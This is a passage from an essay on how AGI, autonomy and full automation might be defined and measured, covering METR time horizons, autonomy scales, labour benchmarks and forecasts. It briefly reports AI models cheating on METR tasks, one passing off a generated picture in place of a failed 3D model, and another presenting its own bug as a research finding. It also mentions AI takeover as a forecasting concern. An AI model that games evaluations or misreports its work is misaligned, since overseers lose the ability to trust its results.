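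Tests with answer keys usually can't be much harder than what the best mathematicians can solve, because someone has to know the answers to write the key. Some puzzles are exceptions. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two enormous primes and ask for the factors, which they will know even though they couldn't have worked them out from the product. But such puzzles test only a narrow range of ability. Once machines can solve nearly every problem that comes with an answer key, examiners have to turn to problems nobody has solved.

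Unsolved problems are not limited by human performance as a test, since a machine that solves one has done something no person had done. They are practical only where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Lean made the Riemann proof easy to check, but a proposed cure for a disease needs years of trials. Unsolved problems are also hard to score, because nobody can say what percentage of mathematics is finished, and the problems people consider important change as others are solved.

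A single named problem makes a good stopping rule, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, either exists or doesn't. A requirement to solve whatever is still open can never be met, because work by Kurt Gödel and Turing in the 1930s implies that no computer program can correctly decide every statement of arithmetic. Some questions would always remain, so a critic who promised to recognise AGI once there were none left would never have to do so. METR's time horizons also have no built-in maximum, because someone can always think of a longer task.

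### How quickly tests wear out

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, from its publication in 2019 until o3 scored 87.5 percent. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 percent by July 2026, less than 16 months later. ARC-AGI-3 went from scores below 1 percent to 99.9 percent in a little over five months. FrontierMath's Tier 4 lasted 14 months. Four tests are too few to establish a trend, and the ARC-AGI-3 figure depends on the adapter, but models passed each new ARC version much faster than the one before.

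Building the tests is slower. Chollet's team began work on ARC-AGI-2 in 2022 and released it about three years later. They had started on ARC-AGI-3 by December 2024, so it took at least 15 months to build, about three times as long as a model took to exhaust it. This is a problem for Chollet's rule, because there could be long periods with no unbeaten test just because the designers are still writing the next one. Someone who looked during such a period might wrongly conclude that tasks easy for people but hard for AI had become impossible to devise.

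### Which tests can end

A test can end if its questions, passing score and conditions, including the harness, are fixed. For example, the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 competition set a threshold of 85 percent for open solutions that run within strict computing limits, and the foundation promised in December 2024 to keep the competition going until someone reached it. Four teams reached it in 2026, and by Faisal's account that ended the format. However, a score of 85 percent on grid puzzles was never supposed to mean AGI.

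Chollet's rule is much closer to what people mean by AGI, but as it stands, nobody could ever show that an AI had met it. It could work if the search for easy tasks had a limit. For example, a team with no stake in the result might get a year to devise tasks that at least nine in ten untrained adults can do, then test an AI on a random sample. If the AI passed 300 in a row, the team could be 95 percent confident that it would fail fewer than one in a hundred tasks of the same kind, because a system that failed one in a hundred would have only a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 (0.99 to the 300th power). The result would apply only to the kinds of task the team had thought of, so a perfect record on ten-minute puzzles would be poor evidence that the AI could do a month-long job unsupervised.

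## How much unsupervised work counts as autonomy

"Autonomous" can describe what an AI system is able to do alone or what people permit it to do alone, and the two can differ. An AI that could do a month-long job alone would still be working under supervision if its employer insisted on approving every step. Conversely, a customer can give her card and a year's travel budget to an assistant that botches one trip in five.

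Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, whatever its ability. In one of their examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, but is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day doing sums unsupervised. A far more capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude worked out why a pipeline had broken, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude wasn't fully autonomous because it stopped to ask, and a more capable model wouldn't be either unless Anthropic stopped requiring it to ask.

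### Scales of permission

Engineers have graded how much a machine may do on its own since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces later scales to theirs. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 7 it does the whole job and has to report afterwards. At level 10 it decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone. The critic who said a truly autonomous travel assistant would decide whether the trip was worth taking was describing level 10, while the company was advertising something closer to level 7.

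SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city in decent weather. A Level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a competent person could, though it may still stop in a blizzard that would stop a person. Even at Level 5, the passenger chooses the destination, a decision that the top level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale doesn't leave to people.

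Feng and colleagues define their five levels by what is left for the user to do. They take one agent and one request, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy, and vary only the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent helps when asked, for example by suggesting searches.
2. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's share at any time.
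3. As a consultant, she gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or wants to do something risky.
5. As an observer, she can watch the agent and switch it off.

All three scales have a highest level, which benchmarks for ability often lack. Once an agent needs no approval for anything, people can give it no further permission except by removing the off switch. But an agent can reach the highest level on a trivial task, as the agent with the calculator does. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is true only if "fully autonomous" also requires a wide range of difficult work. People who want to keep raising the standard for autonomy can therefore require harder and longer tasks.

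### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the best-known measure of how long a task an AI can handle. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The AI then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating.

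METR next fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the task's length. If t is the human time, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever b is, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR says it isn't how long an agent can act alone. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

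### The latest figures, and how far to trust them

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January prediction that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. But the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

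On 20 November, METR published a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The older suite gave a similar rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

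The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting the people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

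METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the older suite. One reason is that timing a person on a week-long task is expensive. Of the 31 tasks in that suite that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates too. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

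Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. Its horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and over 270 hours when METR counted it as success. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval up to 11,400 hours. R&D World quotes METR as saying it considered none of these a robust measurement.

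METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic checks. The people METR times know no more about the project than a new hire would. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the best recent models had reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to support a trend.

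### How reliability changes the standard

A horizon at 50 percent is informative about progress but no use to someone who is about to stop checking. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to convert it in 2025. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

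This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Rearranged, it becomes t = h × log(p) / log(0.5), which gives the longest task an AI can do at a given success rate p. The table applies this to horizons of 16 hours, the most METR's older suite could measure reliably, and 40 hours, a working week.

| Success rate required | Longest task, 16-hour horizon | Longest task, 40-hour horizon |
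|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 12 hours 53 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 6 hours 5 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

So the same system can handle two days' work or a quarter of an hour's, depending on how often its user will tolerate failure. Raising the required success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts the task length by a factor of ten, which is about 3.3 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a user who makes this change has to wait about another year for a system that meets the new standard on tasks of the same length. Users can always ask for another nine, so the demand for reliability has no upper limit, unlike the scales of permission.

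Ord's assumption of a constant chance of failure fitted METR's first results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's own curve gave 15. The assumption fits later figures less well. Huxiu gave Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent, where the assumption implies nearly four hours at 80 percent. METR had apparently not published a horizon for Astra by October, so Huxiu's figures may be for Opus 4.6.

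GPT-5's results suggest why. It solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon on all six attempts. If every minute carried the same risk on every task, it would have done so on only about one in 64, so its failures must depend heavily on the task. A user who can learn which tasks it always solves can stop checking them, even if they are long. But trying again won't help with the tasks it never solves.

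Very short tasks cause another problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. He found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. For an AI with a 16-hour horizon, Ord's formula implies that failures are about fifteen times rarer at two minutes than at 30. The 14-minute figure for 99 percent falls within this range, where difficulty barely changes, so it is an illustration, not a forecast.

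METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of curve. If METR's curve passes through 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent, it reaches 99 percent at about 20 seconds. Ord's formula, starting from the same 12 hours, gives ten minutes.

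People don't fit the formula either. Ord noticed that their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would imply, perhaps because they catch and correct their mistakes. An agent that learned to do this could get much better at long tasks without making fewer mistakes per minute.

Data from inside AI companies give much shorter horizons. Naam's (2026) *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares agents' horizons on the work that OpenAI and Google staff give them with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at 16 and nine minutes. Naam takes the longer horizons from a conversion based on another capability index, not from METR's own measurements, and staff may sometimes ask for things that nobody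 could do. But these problems would have to be large to account for a 33-fold gap, and OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

### What people delegate

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds before Claude stopped. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

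New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. More frequent interruption is compatible with greater trust, because someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, experienced users were moving from collaborator towards observer. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

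By May, people were asking agents to do much longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 80.6 percent of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person over 30 minutes, and 25.6 percent had made one estimated at over eight hours. These figures count anyone who made a single such request, whether or not Codex completed it, but they do show that many people are willing to try handing over a day's work.

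### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman publicly set deadlines for AI autonomy in research. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reports that OpenAI was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, notes that the claim rests on OpenAI's own metrics. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result, as it would have done under its original AGI clause with Microsoft.

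The definition doesn't require the intern to work alone. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that agents finished without help. According to The Rundown AI, these rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Better models may explain only part of the rise, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated.

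An intern who finished a third of her day-long assignments without help might be worth having, especially if she worked several times faster than everybody else and cost less. So the claim is reasonable if "can" means "sometimes does", but false if it means "can be relied on to". The published figures for tasks of up to eight hours also only weakly support a claim about tasks of several days. Performance varies a lot with the kind of work, too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75 percent of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model.

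Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, which it estimates rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. Outsiders can't infer from either company's figure how much research would get done with no people working.

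### The supervision that is left

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the trouble with supervising automation in factories and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. Operators have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the work is hardest, but they have lost practice because the machine does the ordinary work. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the largest investment in operator training.

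In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and brake if the software failed. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a television show on her phone. She behaved badly, but her inattention is consistent with Bainbridge's argument that people struggle to keep watching a machine that rarely fails.

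AI agents also do too much work for people to watch. The Rundown AI reports that by October, OpenAI's agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent all eight hours checking their work would have about 84 minutes for each agent workday. Checking can also require more skill than the original task. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, a day after releasing them, because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A person has to understand an argument very well to find a mistake like that.

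Requiring more approvals won't necessarily help. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals" when the user's only role is to approve. Someone who has correctly approved two hundred requests will probably approve the next one without reading it. She is then acting as an observer without realizing it, although her formal role is still approver.

### Whether accountability sets a limit

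People routinely answer for work they didn't supervise. An airline, for example, is liable for what its staff tell customers even if no manager was listening. Some people nevertheless expect delegation to stop where somebody has to take the blame. A machine can't go to prison or pay damages from its own savings, but it doesn't follow that a person must remain in charge.

The same has been true of software. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay him about C$800, even though nobody at Air Canada had approved the chatbot's answer.

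Legislators can also change who is held responsible. After the crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver, not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and the company behind the system is responsible instead. The British rule seems better because the company, unlike the person in the seat, can improve the software.

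Accountability limits delegation mainly by making it expensive. A company that must pay for its agents' mistakes will have people check the agents' work only where checking costs less than the mistakes would, so it will delegate more as the agents become more reliable. The limit would be much firmer for harms too large for any company or insurer to cover, because a promise to pay for them is worth little and somebody has to prevent them instead.

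Some decisions also need a person for reasons unrelated to error rates. A defendant may be entitled to a judge who has considered his case and can explain the sentence to him, even if a machine would have chosen the same one. This limit comes from what people think they owe one another, so better machines don't change it. But the judge has to read the file, because if she signs whatever the machine recommends, the court has delegated the decision to the machine.

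## What full automation would mean

If a court's judge signs whatever a machine recommends, the machine does the judging but the judge still has the job. Whether that counts as automation depends on whether the word refers to the work or to the job. "Full automation" is even more ambiguous, because people use it for at least five conditions. In this list, each condition except the last comes with a case that meets it but fails the next one.

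1. Machines do all digital work, meaning anything a person could do entirely on a computer. In a town like this, nobody keeps books or draws floor plans for a living, but people still fit the pipes because no machine can.
2. Machines can do every task, at whatever cost. A company could build a robot that restores antique violins, but the market is so small that each repair would cost far more than a craftsman charges.
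3. Machines can do every task more cheaply than people. An airline could save money by flying without pilots, but the law still requires two in the cockpit.
4. Machines actually do every job that people once did for pay. The townspeople no longer work, but as voters, shareholders and customers they still tell the machines what to make, and production would stop without their orders.
5. Machines can maintain and expand their own economy with no people at all.

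The conditions don't have to be met in this order. Machines could be self-sufficient, running mines, power stations and chip factories by themselves, before they can do every task, such as comforting a widow. The differences matter to a government that has promised its citizens an income. If it waits until machines do every paid job, one surviving profession could delay the payments indefinitely. But if it pays as soon as machines can do every task, however expensively, it may start while nearly everyone still has work.

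### How much digital work machines can do

Elon Musk's forecast for the end of 2027, as Huxiu reports it, covers only digital work, which is much narrower than full automation because it doesn't require robots. The forecast is also about what AI will be able to do, so it could come true while companies still employ millions of office workers.

The most direct test of such a forecast uses jobs that freelancers were paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of which came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each consists of a client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours. Three people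 compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Judges found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. The failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

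The best score then rose sixteenfold in just over a year. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent in July 2026. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent on 9 November, or about 99 of the 240 projects, while GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent. Better harnesses explain some of the rise. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would.

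Longer projects were no harder for AI than short ones, whereas METR's longer programming tasks were harder than its short ones. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

People are still needed to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, but it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 percent, while human judges had given it 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was a crude, untextured shape, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, and a judge who never opened the 3D file would have missed this.

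A passing score also doesn't show that the machine is cheaper than a professional. The testers allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5. If every project had used the full budget and the client had also paid for the failures, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. At Fable 5.2's success rate, it would have cost about $360. Both figures are upper limits, because many projects cost less than $150, but they show how much failures add to the price. The index's own measure of savings leaves out failed attempts.

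Even a perfect score on the index wouldn't mean that Musk's forecast had come true. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, belonging to a team or waiting to see results, so the index has no tutoring or project management. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its projects are so well defined and self-contained that high scores wouldn't imply that AI could take over an entire digital profession.

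### Whole jobs

Epoch AI, the organisation behind FrontierMath, has tested whether AI can do its staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI the tasks that make up his job, and it failed all of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended the test to tasks from across the organisation, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results as they would mark an employee's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

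That result is worse than it sounds, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22 percent of its runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for employees.

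Epoch is a single small employer with unusual work, but its tasks resemble a job more than the freelance projects do, because the model has to find out for itself what the organisation wants. There is less evidence about running a business, mainly the San Francisco shop that lost $62,000 and Ajeya Cotra's remark in January that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. Models have improved a great deal since then.

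Agents can also do a great deal of work without eliminating an occupation. OpenAI still employs researchers, although its agents log several workdays for every day a researcher works. Across the economy, Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may not have disclosed AI's role, but the count is small compared with an American workforce of about 170 million. Some clients are even buying more human work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours, though both companies have an interest in that result.

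### Two forecasts 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal during the previous year. Of these, 1,714 estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answers concerned the "full automation of labor", which would be feasible once someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the answers do not estimate when machines would actually replace people.

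Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' probability curves. In the combined forecast, machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but don't reach a 50% chance of doing so in every occupation until 2116.

A job is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet in repeated surveys, researchers have predicted that full automation of labour will come decades after machines master every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to master every task by about 2061, but put full automation of labour 122 years away, in about 2138. In 2022, the same two questions produced dates of 2060 and 2164.

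Grace and colleagues don't know why researchers gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so researchers who expected a war or a collapse might have given later dates for occupations. Some may have thought of physical labour only when they read the word "occupation". The survey offers some evidence against the second explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, and they most often named computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in the sciences. If physical work had been the main reason for the later dates, one would expect more of them to have named physical jobs.

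Researchers may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined how long employers would take to switch. This is an easy mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, makes it too, stating that the later date requires economic deployment, which respondents were told to leave out.

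The order of the questions seems at least as likely a cause. Before the researchers gave dates for all occupations, they had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Anyone who does this will notice how many different occupations would each have to become automatable. If there were only 20 occupations, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being automatable by 2050, the chance that all 20 would be is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. The same arithmetic applies to tasks, but someone who reads "every task" without thinking of examples may picture a typical one. Grace and colleagues could test this by asking a new group to name the hardest task they can think of before giving a date for all tasks.

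Small changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. On average, researchers expected high-level machine intelligence to become 50 percent likely in 17 years when they had to name the year, but in 34 years when they had to give probabilities for fixed years.

Both dates are now mainly of historical interest. The same researchers expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, but it took about three. They expected a machine to be able to wire a new house sooner, in 17 years.

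### Newer forecasts

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues knew of no later survey on that scale, but a smaller panel has since answered a related question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May by AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. AGI can cost up to five times as much as a person under this definition, so a system could meet it and still be too expensive to replace anyone.

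The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that such a system would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the system becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047 under the same condition.

The panel includes many people who aren't AI researchers, so its answers don't show that experts have become more cautious since 2023. In addition, the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so a panellist who expects colleagues to keep raising their standards should give a later date, even if she expects the machines to arrive sooner.

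Forecasts of actual employment are more conservative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, finishing in February 2026. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, their median forecast under rapid AI progress was that 55 percent of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6 percent in 2025. Even in that scenario, they expected machines to fall far short of doing every job.

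### Cotra's self-sufficient machines

Cotra thinks forecasting a concrete event is more useful than arguing about whether AGI has arrived. In January 2026, she proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to replace the term "AGI" with a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This means a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could copy itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

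She writes that just to stay switched on, the machines would have to repair the power grid and their data centres. They could multiply for a while by making their software efficient enough to run more copies on the same hardware. After that, they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power stations. As materials ran short, they would have to make scientific discoveries to find substitutes. Most people who think that AGI is already here would agree that no current system could do this.

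Machines might have all the necessary skills and still not meet the standard, because people run the power stations. Cotra considers it an advantage that the standard depends on actual use. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate themselves within a couple of years of being able to, since they are keen on technology and lightly regulated. That is plausible for chip designers but less so for mines and electricity grids. She suggests that AI companies could take over suppliers that are slow to automate, but a power company has the same regulators whoever owns it.

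Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. In another Planned Obsolescence post, she put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 2.5 percent, compared with 5 percent for AI that dominates the top human experts and 10 percent for the nearly full automation of AI research. Using "AGI" for all three would obscure the fourfold difference between the lowest and highest of these probabilities. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, cites Cotra in recommending that people describe "vivid, concrete milestones" rather than talk about AGI or superintelligence.

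The new milestone is much clearer than AGI, but nobody can run the experiment that would confirm it. Cotra herself expects an ambiguous period when a few people still do odd jobs in the supply chain and it is uncertain whether machines could replace them. Engineers could run a partial test by closing an industrial site to people for a year. The milestone suits her purpose of forecasting whether AI could take over the world, because machines that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop working. It would be a poor trigger for paying people an income, because most of them could lose their jobs long before machines could do all the remaining work, such as running a quartz mine.

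### Work that people want a human to do

Some work seems to resist automation because customers want a person to do it. Surveys usually set this work aside. Grace and colleagues told researchers to ignore respects in which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, excluded tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans" and also gave jury service as its example. The second description fits juries better, because a legislature could let machines serve on them. A role may stay human because the law reserves it for people, because people prefer it that way, or because a machine couldn't possibly fill it, as with being someone's grandmother. These reasons have different consequences.

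Whether judges must be human is mostly a matter of law. If a country repealed that requirement, a machine could hear cases there the next day. Some defendants would still object, though those who only wanted mercy might change their minds if the machine's sentences were lenient.

People would keep human carers mostly out of preference, and only for part of the job. A care worker lifts people, washes them, checks their pills and keeps them company. An old man might prefer a robot to lift him into the bath, because he finds it less embarrassing, and still want a person to talk to afterwards. One way to find out why he wants a person is to ask whether he would mind if the friendly voice on the telephone had been a machine all along. If he would mind, better machines won't help. Otherwise he wants good conversation, which a machine may be able to provide. His grandchildren may feel differently,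 and he may change his mind if a human carer costs ten times as much.

An athlete's work is impossible to automate. A motorcycle can cover the marathon course faster than any runner, and nobody thinks it has automated running. People still follow Magnus Carlsen's chess games, although computers play better than he does. Spectators pay to see a human being do something difficult, and a machine can't supply that however good it gets. Memoirs are similar, because a machine can write a moving account of a childhood in Ohio but can't have had that childhood. Such jobs can still disappear without being automated. If crowds came to prefer robot football, human footballers would be out of work.

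The clergy combine all three. A machine can already write a sermon, but some parishioners would prefer to hear it from a person. A church's rule that only people may be ordained works much like a law, and the church could in principle change it. But a Catholic who believes that only a validly ordained priest can consecrate the bread and wine would think that a machine saying the same words had consecrated nothing. An atheist economist would record her belief as a strong preference, and she would behave the same way as a customer whichever of them was right.

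"Machines can do every task" is incoherent if the tasks include winning a race as a human being, so it needs an exception for work that is human by definition. "Machines do every job" is coherent, but it could come true only if people stopped paying for human athletes and priests as well as human accountants. Cotra's condition avoids these problems because her machines would have no defendants, patients, parishioners or spectators to serve. For the same reason, it does not establish how much work would remain in a society that still had people.

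A government using full automation as its stopping rule would therefore have to list the exceptions in advance. It could, for example, count only the hours people spend on paid work that a machine could do equally well. That would exclude footballers, but someone would still have to decide whether to count carers' hours.

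## Whether human work would run out

Exceptions for priests or carers cover only work that exists today. In the past, when machines took over a job, many people found work in jobs that hadn't existed before. The goalposts move in the economy too, because each time machines learn a task, people start earning a living from another that machines can't do yet. Human work would run out if people stopped finding such tasks, or if machines learned each new one as soon as it appeared.

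### Job titles that are newer than 1940

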